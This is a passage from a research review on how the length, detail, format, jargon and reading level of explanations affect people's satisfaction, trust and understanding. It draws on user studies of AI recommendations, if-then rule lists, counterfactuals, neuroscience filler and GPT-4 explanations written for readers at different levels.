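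In a study of 128 people, half rated the short explanations and half the fuller ones. The fuller ones generally scored higher. When another 65 people compared the two directly, 48 said the fuller style made them more confident in the agent's ability, while 15 chose the short style. The results were similar when they imagined a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

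The fuller explanations weren't always longer, however. The paper prints four pairs of examples:

| Move | Words in short explanation | Words in fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 22 |
| Up | 17 | 18 |
| Left | 13 | 37 |
| Down | 12 | 34 |

The short explanation for the frog's move to the right is that there were cars to the left and in front. The fuller one is that the centre gives the frog more time to react to cars from either side. Both have the same number of words, but the second shows some planning. Participants often gave such foresight as a reason for their confidence. Many also wrote that an explanation's accuracy about the situation, not its length, made it understandable. Ehsan and colleagues varied the information the networks received, and differences in length were a by-product.

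People also preferred more detail in a study of training-data explanations, which describe the data that developers used to build an AI system. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested summary and detailed versions with 32 people. The detailed versions led to higher ratings for trust, fairness and understanding, although they took more mental effort.

The effort wasn't very great. In a separate account of the study, Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, put the average at 3.5 out of 7 for the detailed versions, so the study doesn't show what happens when an explanation is really tiring. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others. People may like to have the details available even if they don't read them all. The two versions had the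 same core content at different depths, so the detailed one added both information and words. (A project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a conflicting account in which people preferred the summaries, but the two papers agree with each other.)

Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, in *Why should I trust you?*, expected the opposite, that detail would overload ordinary consumers and make them feel they understood less. They tested this on the websites of two fictional companies. In the first experiment, 249 people received a personalised nutrition and wellness plan. The brief explanation listed the main factors behind the plan in 55 words, and the detailed one, at 120 words, also described the calculation. In the second, 235 people received a car insurance recommendation with an explanation of 53 or 398 words.

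In both experiments, more detailed explanations increased people's perceived understanding and their confidence in the system. Perceived understanding rose by about 0.25 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.50) in the first experiment, and by 0.45 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.78) in the second among people who saw the explanation automatically.

The detailed insurance explanation added over five times as many words as the detailed wellness one, but the gain was less than twice as large. This is weak evidence that the benefit of detail levels off, because the services and participants were different and the intervals overlap a lot. An explanation of 398 words did better than one of 53, which suggests that the threshold from the route study doesn't apply everywhere. A person buying insurance may have more questions than a person choosing a route. The detailed versions described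 the calculation, so the experiments can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of length.

### Fewer words with the same main content

Researchers can also start with a full explanation and remove words while keeping the main points. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) came close to this in a study of explanations for smartwatches. The 44 participants watched short first-person videos of everyday activities. After each video, a simulated watch recommended an action, such as opening an app, and participants accepted or dismissed it.

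Some recommendations came with a scrollable prose explanation, and others with only four labelled items: the wearer's likely goal, their activity, an object and their location. Participants decided 2.7 seconds faster with the labels than with the prose, reported less mental effort in reading them, and accepted about 7 percentage points more of the recommendations. Trust and perceived understanding did not differ significantly between the two.

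However, they were half a point less satisfied with the labels than with the prose on a seven-point scale. The difference was not quite significant (p = .053), but it agrees with the interviews, in which participants said that the labels were easy to read but that they missed the detail and natural wording of the prose. Acceptance was higher with the labels even though satisfaction was lower, so the rise in acceptance in the route study doesn't necessarily mean that people liked the longer explanations more.

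The labels kept the main facts but left out the sentences that connected them, so readers had to work out why being in a kitchen and holding a bowl might call for a cooking video. The study therefore mostly varied words and format, but the labels probably also lost some information about the reasoning. A stricter test would compare the prose with shorter prose that made the same connections.

### Details on demand

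If some people want a short explanation and others a long one, a system could start with the short one and show the rest when the user presses a button. Designers have used this approach, called progressive disclosure, since early word processors. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommends it for AI explanations, on the grounds that people also explain things to each other only when the situation calls for it. A system that predicts someone's risk could show the score with a one-sentence explanation, then add charts of the most important factors if the user asks.

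Progressive disclosure has had mixed effects on ratings at best. In the study of training-data explanations, it made people feel that they had learned more, but it didn't reliably reduce mental effort or change their trust. In the insurance experiment, it removed the gain in perceived understanding that came from more detail.

| How the explanation appeared | Perceived understanding, 53 words | Perceived understanding, 398 words |
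|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| After pressing a button | 3.64 | 3.59 |

Nizette and colleagues suggest that people found the information more of a burden when they had to manage it themselves. A simpler possibility is that many people never pressed the button to open the explanation, so it made no difference to them whether it had 53 words or 398. The researchers do not report how many people opened it. The button design did not significantly change the extent to which added detail raised assurance, although the estimate pointed in the same direction.

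Wang and colleagues also tested a version that displayed the four labels automatically only when the system's confidence in its recommendation was low. Otherwise, people had to tap to see them. Thirty of the 44 participants disliked the extra effort, and satisfaction with the recommendations was 0.43 points lower than when the labels were always visible. The explanation had only four items, so there was little to gain from hiding it.

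People may respond better when they can change the length of a text they have already seen. In *Shorter and Simpler* (2025), 194 people asked Google's Gemini about four health topics, and some were allowed or required to shorten or lengthen its answers. This gave them a greater sense of control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. However, the study tested whole answers, not explanations of decisions. The link between control and satisfaction is also only a correlation, so being satisfied for other reasons may have made people feel more in control.

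### Differences between readers

An average rating can level off because every reader has enough detail, or because some want more while others want less. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences among 31 people with scientific publications. Their system recommended tweets and explained them at three levels, mostly with graphics. The basic level highlighted matching interests, the intermediate level showed a chart of similarity scores, and the advanced level showed the algorithm's steps.

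People who were less familiar with data graphics trusted the explanations more at each level, while those with more experience trusted the intermediate one most. Unexpectedly, people who enjoy difficult thinking found the advanced explanation least satisfying. Their comments suggest this was because some of the text was too small to read and the explanation used example values instead of their own data. They seem to have wanted details about their own recommendations but got a general description of the algorithm.

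These differences are tentative. The researchers ran 42 tests, comparing six personal characteristics with seven ratings, and found six significant relations, where chance alone would produce about two. Dividing 31 people into high and low scorers left only about 15 in each group. The levels also differed in content and design, not only in detail, so a reader who disliked the advanced explanation might have liked a longer one about their own data.

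## Rule lists and counterfactual explanations

Ratings of recommendations tended to level off as explanations got longer, but in two sets of experiments with lists of if-then rules, ratings clearly fell. People had to use these rules to answer a question, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Checking an answer against rules

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read that a machine learning system had studied which foods some aliens preferred, or which medicines suited them. For each alien, they saw a few observations, a recommended food or drug, and a set of rules as the explanation. They had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could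 answer from prior knowledge, and they wrote the rules themselves instead of taking them from a real system.

In an invented example in the same style, the alien is cold and humming, and the system recommends an apple, which is a fruit.

| Short version | Long version |
|---|---|
| cold and humming → fruit or grains | sleepy or outdoors → dairy |
| sleepy or outdoors → dairy | cold and sleepy → vegetables or spices |
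| | humming and outdoors → dairy or grains |
| | reading and dancing → spices |
| | cold and humming → fruit or grains |
| | humming and reading → vegetables |

The recommendation is right in both versions, and the same rule supports it. But the long version has four more rules, and readers must check three of them more closely because they mention "cold" or "humming". The extra rules cover other situations, so they don't help justify recommending the apple.

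Narayanan and colleagues varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10), the number of terms after the arrow, how often the observed conditions appeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a label that other rules can use for a combination of conditions, as in "cold or sleepy → grumpy". After each answer, participants rated the quality of the explanation from 1 to 10.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments with 900 new participants and added two tasks. In one, people chose a suitable food or drug themselves. In the other, they worked out whether the verdict would change if one observation were different. In the long version above, for example, the apple would no longer suit an alien that was reading instead of cold, because the last rule would apply. This time, people rated how hard the explanation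 was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

### Slower answers and lower ratings

The table shows how much each change added to the response time and the rating. The first number in each cell is for the food experiments and the second for the medicine experiments.

| Change to the rules | Seconds, 2018 | Quality (1–10), 2018 | Seconds, 2019 | Difficulty (1–5), 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.77, 3.30 | −0.17, −0.19 | 1.01, 1.17 | 0.05, 0.05 |
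| One more term after the arrow | 1.34, 1.68 | −0.19, −0.03 | 1.57, 2.35 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| One more new concept | 8.44, 4.60 | −0.21, −0.02 | 5.88, 6.04 | 0.25, 0.18 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −15.3, −11.8 | 0.30, 0.37 | −7.93, −13.0 | −0.12, −0.23 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.40, 2.13 | −0.18, −0.15 | 0.88, 1.90 | 0.07, 0.06 |

In the 2018 experiments, going from 2 lines to 10 made people about 30 seconds slower with foods and 26 seconds slower with medicines. It also lowered the quality rating by 1.3 and 1.5 points out of 10, respectively. In 2019, the same change added only 8 or 9 seconds and raised rated difficulty by 0.4 points. The number of lines had a highly significant effect on ratings in all four experiments. Some of the smaller effects, such as the effect of repetition on time in 2019, could easily be due to chance.

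Lage and colleagues wrote only one set of rules for each combination of levels, so their comparison of lengths depends on six sets, however many people took part. The two papers agree, which helps offset this limitation.

The results for new concepts suggest that the number of words isn't the main problem. Suppose two rules both depend on whether the alien is cold or sleepy.

| Concept named | Concept written out |
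|---|---|
| cold or sleepy → grumpy | (cold or sleepy) and humming → fruit |
| grumpy and humming → fruit | (cold or sleepy) and outdoors → dairy |
| grumpy and outdoors → dairy | |

Both versions have 12 words, but people were 8 to 15 seconds slower with named concepts. The researchers had expected the names to help by breaking the reasoning into smaller steps. But a reader who meets "grumpy" has to find the line that defines it and then come back, so texts of equal length can take different amounts of work.

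### Accuracy

Both papers conclude that the changes to the rules had little effect on accuracy. This fits the 2019 results, in which extra lines did not significantly change the proportion of correct answers (p = .24 for medicines and .84 for foods).

The 2018 results are less clear. Narayanan and colleagues report coefficients of −0.012 and −0.017 per line from what they describe as a logistic regression, but the numbers make more sense as changes in the proportion of correct answers. Logistic coefficients this small would mean almost no change in accuracy, and with only about a thousand answers per experiment, they could not have produced the reported p values of .004 and .0001. If the coefficients are changes in proportion, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points with foods and 14 with medicines between 2 lines and 10.

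The instructions probably reduced the effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed and gave them no time limit, so people could handle a longer list by taking more time. In pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly.

The researchers also analysed only people who had passed a set of practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 participants in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019. Some of the people they excluded may have been careless, but others must have found the rules too hard, and long lists might have caused them more trouble.

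### Why longer rule sets got worse ratings

Participants' ratings seem to largely reflect how hard they found the task they had just done. Lage and colleagues call their measure "subjective satisfaction", but its scale runs from easy to hard. In the conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), they call it "subjective difficulty of use", which is a better description.

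The task also affected ratings more than length did. In the experiments on length, asking people whether a changed observation would alter the verdict raised difficulty ratings by about one point compared with asking them to choose a food or drug. This was more than twice the effect of adding eight lines, although the sets of rules had the same structure. If people had been judging the rules as a piece of writing, the question should have mattered much less.

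Someone reading a paragraph about a restaurant can skim the dull parts and still rate it highly for detail. With a list of rules, they have to check the lines to find out which are irrelevant. Longer lists therefore take more work in this task, and the extra lines don't make up for it by giving more reasons.

Pay may have exaggerated the effect. In 2019, participants on Mechanical Turk received a flat $3 for a session that took about 19 minutes on average, so they earned more per hour if they finished faster. Lage and colleagues warn that ratings may have followed response times for this reason. They leave open whether people would prefer the same rules without a task or a reason to hurry.

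In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed people pairs of rules that a computer had learned from data on traffic accidents, cities, films and mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases. Participants only had to say which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. They had no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four topics they weakly preferred longer ones. The researchers paid per judgment, but they reduced the incentive to rush by removing anyone who spent less than three minutes on a page.

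Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish between a rule that people can apply without mistakes and one that they accept as an explanation. One rule learned from the mushroom data is that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul. It covers 2,160 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. Another rule has five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, and covers 2,192 mushrooms, also all poisonous. The rule about smell is easier to use, but the longer one gives a fuller picture of the mushroom, and the researchers find it more convincing.

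However, this study differs from the alien experiments in more than its lack of a task. Each condition in a longer mushroom rule is true of the mushroom being explained, so it can look like another piece of evidence, whereas most of the extra lines in the alien experiments were irrelevant to the case being explained. To isolate the effect of having a task, researchers would have to show the same rules to people with and without one, and pay everyone by the hour.

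People can also prefer a shorter explanation because the longer one includes unnecessary information. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, studied systems that coordinate choices among several people, such as meeting times. Their explanations compare the cost of the system's choice with the cost of an alternative. In one example, the system's choice costs 2 and the alternative costs 5, with 2 from one constraint and 3 from another. The 3 alone shows that the alternative is worse, so a shorter explanation can leave out the other constraint. In their user study, people preferred shorter explanations.

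The explanation length people prefer may not be the one that helps them most. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of explanations that list concepts. The most popular choice was fewer than 16 concepts, but people were most accurate with at most 8.

### Satisfaction with counterfactual explanations

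Some counterfactual explanations also require work from the reader, because they list what a person would have to change to get a different result. The counterfactual answers in the driving study were long and received low ratings, but they didn't require the reader to do anything.

Domnich and colleagues analysed 30 explanations of this practical kind. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers made them, mostly from the output of real algorithms, and sometimes altered them to vary their quality. One is for a 31-year-old with an increased risk of diabetes, who would need to lower their glucose level from 173 to 130 and raise their insulin level from 160 to 181 to avoid the risk. The question gives the normal insulin range as 16 to 166, so the second change makes the explanation longer by adding what looks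 like bad advice.

The researchers removed 10 of the 206 participants for careless answers, which left 196 people and 5,880 sets of ratings. They then used linear regression to predict each person's satisfaction from their seven other ratings of the same explanation. All ratings ran from 1 to 6 except complexity, which ran from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex).

| Rating | What people judged | Coefficient | Coefficient without trust and feasibility |
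|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the result | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes are practical and realistic | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation is sufficient | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | Whether it is too simple or too complex | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | Whether its parts fit together | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | Whether it is unbiased | 0.02 | 0.18 |
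| Understandability | Whether the phrasing is clear | −0.07 | −0.08 |

A coefficient of 0.36 means that satisfaction was 0.36 points higher for each additional point of trust when the other ratings were the same. The seven ratings together explained 76 percent of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than trust and feasibility explained 58 percent. When the researchers fitted a linear model to 24 explanations and tested it on the other six, it explained about 72 percent on average.

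The model fits very well, but the ratings overlap in meaning. Domnich and colleagues defined satisfaction as how effectively the explanation shows the way to a different outcome. Someone who gives a low trust rating because they don't believe the changes would work can hardly rate satisfaction highly. The model also doesn't account for some people giving higher ratings in general. The negative coefficient for understandability is probably a by-product of such overlaps, since people were more satisfied with explanations they found easier to understand.

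The coefficients suggest why a longer explanation could be better or worse. If a second recommended change makes an explanation seem one point more complete but one point less feasible, predicted satisfaction falls by 0.19 points. If it also makes people one point more confident that the plan would work, predicted satisfaction rises by 0.17 points instead. These are only correlations, so an experiment might give different figures, but they show how the effect of additional text could depend on what it requires the reader to do.

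### Rated complexity and measured length

Domnich and colleagues suggest that more detail needn't reduce satisfaction, because rated complexity was largely independent of the other ratings. But their complexity scale measures whether the amount of detail suits the reader, not how much there is. One person may rate a 40-word explanation −1 and another may rate it +1. Some participants rated nearly all the explanations as complex and others rated them as simpler, so the scores partly reflect differences between raters. Lim and Oppenheimer's judges gave scores that closely matched word count, but they used a scale with no ideal in the middle, so the match may not hold for Domnich and colleagues' scale.

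The small positive coefficient for complexity is easy to misread because the ideal is in the middle. In the following invented example, satisfaction depends only on how far an explanation is from the ideal.

| Complexity rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 10 | 28 | 42 | 16 | 4 |
| Satisfaction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The best straight line through these 100 ratings has a slope of +0.20 and explains only 8 percent of the variation, even though complexity completely determines satisfaction in them. The slope is positive because more people found the explanations too simple than too complex. The real ratings were also on the "too simple" side on average, at −0.26. The coefficient of 0.08 may therefore mainly reflect people's dislike of explanations they found too simple.

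A model could allow for this by including the square of the complexity rating $C$ as well as the rating itself:

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 C^2 + \text{other ratings}$$

If $\beta_2$ is negative, satisfaction $S$ rises to a peak at $C = -\beta_1/(2\beta_2)$ and then falls. Domnich and colleagues didn't fit this model, but they tried two methods that can fit a curve. When tested on a random fifth of the ratings, a decision tree explained slightly more of the variation than a straight-line model (75.5 percent against 73.7), and a random forest explained about the same amount as the straight-line model. So a curve probably adds little once the other ratings are known. Complexity may still matter, because people who find an explanation too simple are also likely to call it incomplete, and the effect of complexity on satisfaction may be attributed to completeness in the model.

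The explanations also varied less in rated complexity than in other ways. The researchers used different lengths and numbers of recommendations to vary complexity, but its average ratings ran only from −1.03 to 0.84, so on average people found none of the explanations extremely complex. Average feasibility ratings ran from 1.34 to 5.11, almost the whole scale, partly because some explanations recommended impossible changes, such as a different place of birth. Complexity's narrower range gave it less chance to predict satisfaction.

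Neither paper reports the correlation between word count and satisfaction. The explanations and ratings are public, so anyone could calculate it. But with only 30 explanations, the correlation between word count and average satisfaction would have to be at least about .36 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a weaker relation could easily go undetected.

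## Technical words and reading level

In the experiments with rule lists, new labels such as "grumpy" slowed people down even when the number of words stayed the same. But technical language can make a poor explanation more satisfying, and several experiments have controlled for length to test whether this effect comes from the technical words or just from the extra words.

### Adding jargon and swapping it in

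Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people on how jargon affects ratings of scientific explanations. The researchers wrote the explanations for the first eight experiments, and earlier participants wrote those rated in the last.

The first three experiments had over 730 participants each and covered the same three topics: how crystals called wine diamonds form, why some candy gives off light when crushed, and why scented candles might cause bladder cancer. Everyone read one explanation of each topic. One had no jargon, one had jargon added, and in one the jargon replaced some of the plain words. These are the three versions of a circular explanation of the candy, which merely restates that crushing it produces light:

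| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No jargon | "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light" | 10 |
| Jargon added | "Because candy is crushed and charged leptons collide, this can release visible light", plus a phrase describing the light as electromagnetic | 19 |
| Jargon swapped in | "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released" | 10 |

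The second experiment used minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism, and the third used complete ones, which described every step. For the candy, the steps were that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy that can be absorbed and re-emitted as visible light. The plain and swapped versions were always about the same length, at 10 to 15 words for circular explanations, 24 or 25 for minimal ones and 39 to 44 for complete ones. The versions with added jargon were longer, at 19 to 22, 34 to 37 and 55 to 62 words respectively.

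Participants used seven-point scales to rate how satisfying and comprehensible each explanation was. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for explanations with jargon than for the plain version.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon swapped in | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
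| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The changes of 0.10 points or less are too small to distinguish from no effect. The others are clear.

Replacing plain words with jargon in circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.40 points without adding words, so length can't be the reason. People also reported that the versions with jargon were harder to understand.

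In all three experiments, explanations with added jargon scored about 0.3 points higher on satisfaction than those with jargon swapped in for plain words. Length could explain this, since the versions with added jargon were roughly 10 to 20 words longer. But they also kept the plain wording, while the swapped explanation of the candy, for example, doesn't mention candy. People also found the versions with added jargon easier to understand, by a similar margin. The experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

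Adding jargon also raised satisfaction less than adding content did. The plain circular explanations had an estimated satisfaction rating of about 2.8, which rose to about 3.5 with added jargon. The plain minimal explanations, only a few words longer than the circular ones with jargon, had a rating of about 3.9. Different people rated the circular and minimal explanations, but the topics and scales were the same.

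### Filling gaps

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice when a circular explanation leaves something out, but assume that technical words supply the missing part. Readers can see that the plain explanation of the candy doesn't explain why crushing it makes light. When they read the version with leptons, they may assume that the collisions are the reason, even if they don't know what a lepton is. A complete explanation has no obvious gap, so jargon only makes it harder to read.

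In a test of this, 1,014 people rated how far explanations had gaps, meaning that they lacked information a complete explanation would need. Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.80 points and made people see fewer gaps. Adding it to complete explanations had no detectable effect on satisfaction. A mediation analysis split the effect on satisfaction with circular explanations into 0.48 points that went along with the change in perceived gaps and a remainder of 0.37 points.

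The analysis supports the proposal but can't prove it, since people may report fewer gaps in an explanation because they like it. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but it did so for both complete and circular explanations, so perceived expertise can't easily explain why jargon raised satisfaction only for the circular ones.

Real jargon may also give some readers useful information. A person who remembers that electrons are leptons learns from the candy explanation that particles collide. In the next experiment, with 509 people, the researchers therefore scrambled the letters of the technical words. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". People still found circular explanations more satisfying with these words than without them. The effect was about 0.42 points, roughly half as large as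 with real jargon, so words that people partly recognise may account for some of the benefit.

A further experiment, with 1,012 people, removed more of the recognisable words. For example, "base excision repair", a way in which cells mend DNA, became "bensatonicity". Each person rated one explanation, presented as a social media post, with or without invented jargon. The posts had 26 to 44 words without the jargon and 26 to 45 with it. Satisfaction was about 0.29 points higher with the invented words, and lower ratings for gaps accounted for all of the difference. Neither length nor real information can explain this result, so it is good evidence that wording alone can raise a rating.

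If people only assume that jargon fills a gap in an explanation, it should appeal to them less once they look for what it explains. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated explanations, tried to answer a follow-up question, and then rated them again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. For circular explanations, jargon raised ratings by about 0.95 points before the question and 0.55 after it.

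In another experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations and then explained the same topics in their own words. Writing their own explanations reduced the advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, and satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13, perhaps because people found they couldn't do much better themselves. Jargon kept about half of its advantage in both experiments, even though people had just done a task that should have exposed the problem.

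Reading jargon had also made people think they could explain a topic better. However, only 22 percent of the usable explanations written after reading jargon contained any. Another 421 people rated the explanations for quality. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written after reading a plain version. Those without jargon scored only 0.14 points higher, which could be chance. The researchers didn't decide who would keep the jargon, so the people who did may have understood the topic better or written more carefully.

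### Filler and irrelevant neuroscience

If people readily assume that additional text fills a gap, ordinary filler might work as well as jargon. In 2008, a group of psychologists reported that people were more satisfied with explanations of psychological findings that included irrelevant statements about the brain, especially if the explanation was bad. But the statements also made the explanations longer, so length may have contributed to the effect.

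Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of neuroscience and length. They used four findings, including that babies can do simple arithmetic. Each had a good explanation, taken from the original researchers or a textbook, and a bad one that restated the finding. They lengthened the explanations without neuroscience by adding superfluous psychological wording, and shortened those with neuroscience to the original length of those without. Then 204 students and 177 online workers rated the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

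| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad explanations | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With and without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long and short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

Longer explanations raised ratings by about as much as irrelevant neuroscience did, and the two effects were independent. Each effect was roughly a third as large as the difference in ratings between good and bad explanations. This is stronger evidence that length itself affects ratings than any of the correlations in the driving study or the Reddit answers, because the researchers deliberately added words that contributed nothing to the explanation.

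However, the effect was close to zero for two of the four findings. Women rated long explanations higher than short ones (0.38 against −0.03), while men rated them about the same (0.27 against 0.33), a difference the researchers couldn't explain. The 0.22 figure also combines two changes, adding filler to plain explanations and cutting words from those with neuroscience, which the researchers don't report separately.

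Other kinds of filler have been less effective at raising ratings. Weisberg and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fernandez-Duque and others in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings but irrelevant social psychology did not. Zemla's group likewise found no clear benefit from irrelevant details about soil or strawberries. Filler may have to look relevant to work. Superfluous psychological wording could easily pass for part of a psychological explanation, but the colour of soil particles has no obvious connection with a landslide.

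The neuroscience effect did not require technical vocabulary. In another experiment, some people read explanations that mentioned only "brain scans" or a "visual area", and others read versions with terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both versions averaged about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for the short explanations without neuroscience. This fits the gap-filling account, since a plain reference to the brain can sound like a cause.

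The neuroscience results fit that account less well in another respect. For the most part, Cruz and Lombrozo found a benefit of jargon only for circular explanations, but Weisberg and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of neuroscience on good and bad explanations. Perhaps the good explanations in the Weisberg study were also brief enough to seem incomplete.

Irrelevant neuroscience can make it harder to tell a good explanation from a bad one of similar length. When 260 people compared pairs of short explanations, they chose the good one 64 percent of the time when neither mentioned the brain, but 52 percent when only the bad one did. Guessing would give about 33 percent, because people could also answer that the two were equal.

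A newer study, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect depends on the reader. It collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to a senior research post in neuroscience or a related field. The irrelevant neuroscience was an extra sentence, and there was no filler of the same length for comparison, so the study can't separate the effect of neuroscience from the effect of length. It does show that a longer explanation isn't always more satisfying.

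The additional sentence raised ratings among people with little expertise. In the researchers' statistical model, it had almost no effect on ratings from people with a natural sciences degree and lowered ratings from those with a neuroscience doctorate. If extra words raised ratings regardless of content, the experts should also have rated the longer versions higher.

In a classroom exercise by the same researchers, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of a single finding, from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the sentence about the brain and 0.28 with it. The bad one averaged −0.04 without the sentence and 0.07 with it. Online participants with similar education showed much the same preference for the good explanation without neuroscience when they rated explanations of this finding.

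Some of the variation in ratings comes from the topics rather than the readers. In the online study, ratings varied about as much among the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. The 2015 experiment used only four findings, so its estimate of the effect of length could have been considerably different with four others.

Väth and colleagues correctly cite the 2015 experiment among studies showing that length alone doesn't explain the appeal of neuroscience. However, length did have an effect of its own in that experiment.

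### Explanations for different educational levels

Experts and beginners may want quite different wording, so reading difficulty could matter mainly through how well it suits the reader. To study this, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, assembled 13,392 "why" questions on subjects from physics to law. They had language models answer each one for readers at three levels of education: elementary school, high school, and a PhD in the subject. People judged the level and usefulness of some of the answers, but did not rate satisfaction or quality.

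The table gives averages for GPT-4. The character counts are calculated from the paper's reading times, which assume 14.69 milliseconds per character. A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means an easier text.

| Intended reader | Characters | Words per sentence | Words outside the 2,000 most common | Flesch Reading Ease | School level of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 430 | 18.4 | 43% | 53.8 | 10th to 12th grade |
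| High school | 720 | 19.2 | 49% | 45.5 | College |
| Graduate school | 950 | 20.0 | 55% | 34.7 | College |

GPT-4 changed the length of its explanations much more than the length of its sentences. Its explanations for graduates were over twice as long as those for people with an elementary education, but their sentences were less than two words longer on average. The elementary explanations still averaged a readability score suited to the last years of high school. A small DeepSeek model adjusted the difficulty even less. Its graduate explanations were about 50 percent longer than its elementary ones, but the readability score fell only from 34.4 for the elementary explanations to 31.0 for the graduate ones.

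To see whether people noticed the intended level, the researchers had three people judge each of GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions. The majority judgment matched the intended level only about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. People judged most of the explanations to be at high school level.

For 40 questions, the researchers also collected explanations by hand from the web, using Reddit for the elementary level, blogs and general websites for high school, and research papers for graduates. People's judgments matched the intended level for 79 percent of these explanations. Readers can evidently tell the levels apart when the texts differ enough, though this was a fairly easy test because a passage from a research paper is easy to recognise by its style.

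Joshi and colleagues then checked which measures of GPT-4's text best matched the level people perceived. They used the correlation ratio, which is 0 if a measure has the same average at every perceived level and 1 if the perceived level accounts for all of its variation.

| Measure | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|
| Reading time, based on characters | .51 |
| Share of uncommon words | .44 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | .43 |
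| Number of sentences | .36 |
| Dale-Chall readability | .32 |
| Linsear Write readability | .29 |
| Words per sentence | .18 |

A measure that is effectively a character count predicted an explanation's level better than all three readability formulas. This supports using simple counts, at least for GPT-4's explanations, but the reason may be specific to how the model responded to the prompts. It wrote more for advanced readers, so longer explanations were usually more advanced. If it had written the same amount for everyone, the number of characters would not have helped predict the level.

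People's comments suggest that single technical terms also influenced how they judged reading level. They rated an explanation of the brain's folds at graduate level, although GPT-4 had written it for high school readers, and one person called the word "gyri" specialised terminology. They rated an elementary explanation of blood types at high school level, seemingly in part because it used the word "antigens". Formulas based on syllables can easily miss this difficulty, because a technical word like "gyri" can have fewer syllables than a common word like "animal".

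A second study tested usefulness with adults who had an elementary education, a high school education, or a graduate education in physics or psychology. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to the reader and connected it to something they already knew. If it introduced nothing new, the reader got the next more advanced version, if there was one. If it introduced a new concept but didn't connect it to something the reader knew, they got the next simpler version.

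The study used only GPT-4 explanations that people had already judged to be at the intended level. Readers still found the hand-collected explanations informative more often than these, by about 20 percent in relative terms. The difference was greatest for more educated readers. Physics graduates found a GPT-4 explanation at their own level informative for only 19 percent of the questions. An explanation that people judge to be at graduate level can therefore be of little use to a graduate.

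Part of the problem was that many questions were about everyday things. One psychology graduate read a long graduate-level answer about why people sleep and dismissed it as common knowledge. Rewording an explanation can't teach people something they already know, but the hand-collected explanations did better on the same questions, so the content of GPT-4's explanations must have been partly responsible. This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may adapt to their readers much better.

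Differences between readers could also help explain why readability didn't predict the quality of the Reddit answers. If beginners prefer easy texts and experts prefer difficult ones, their preferences can cancel out in an average, even though reading level matters to both. To test this, researchers would need to measure raters' knowledge of each topic before collecting their quality ratings.

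## Votes between chatbot answers

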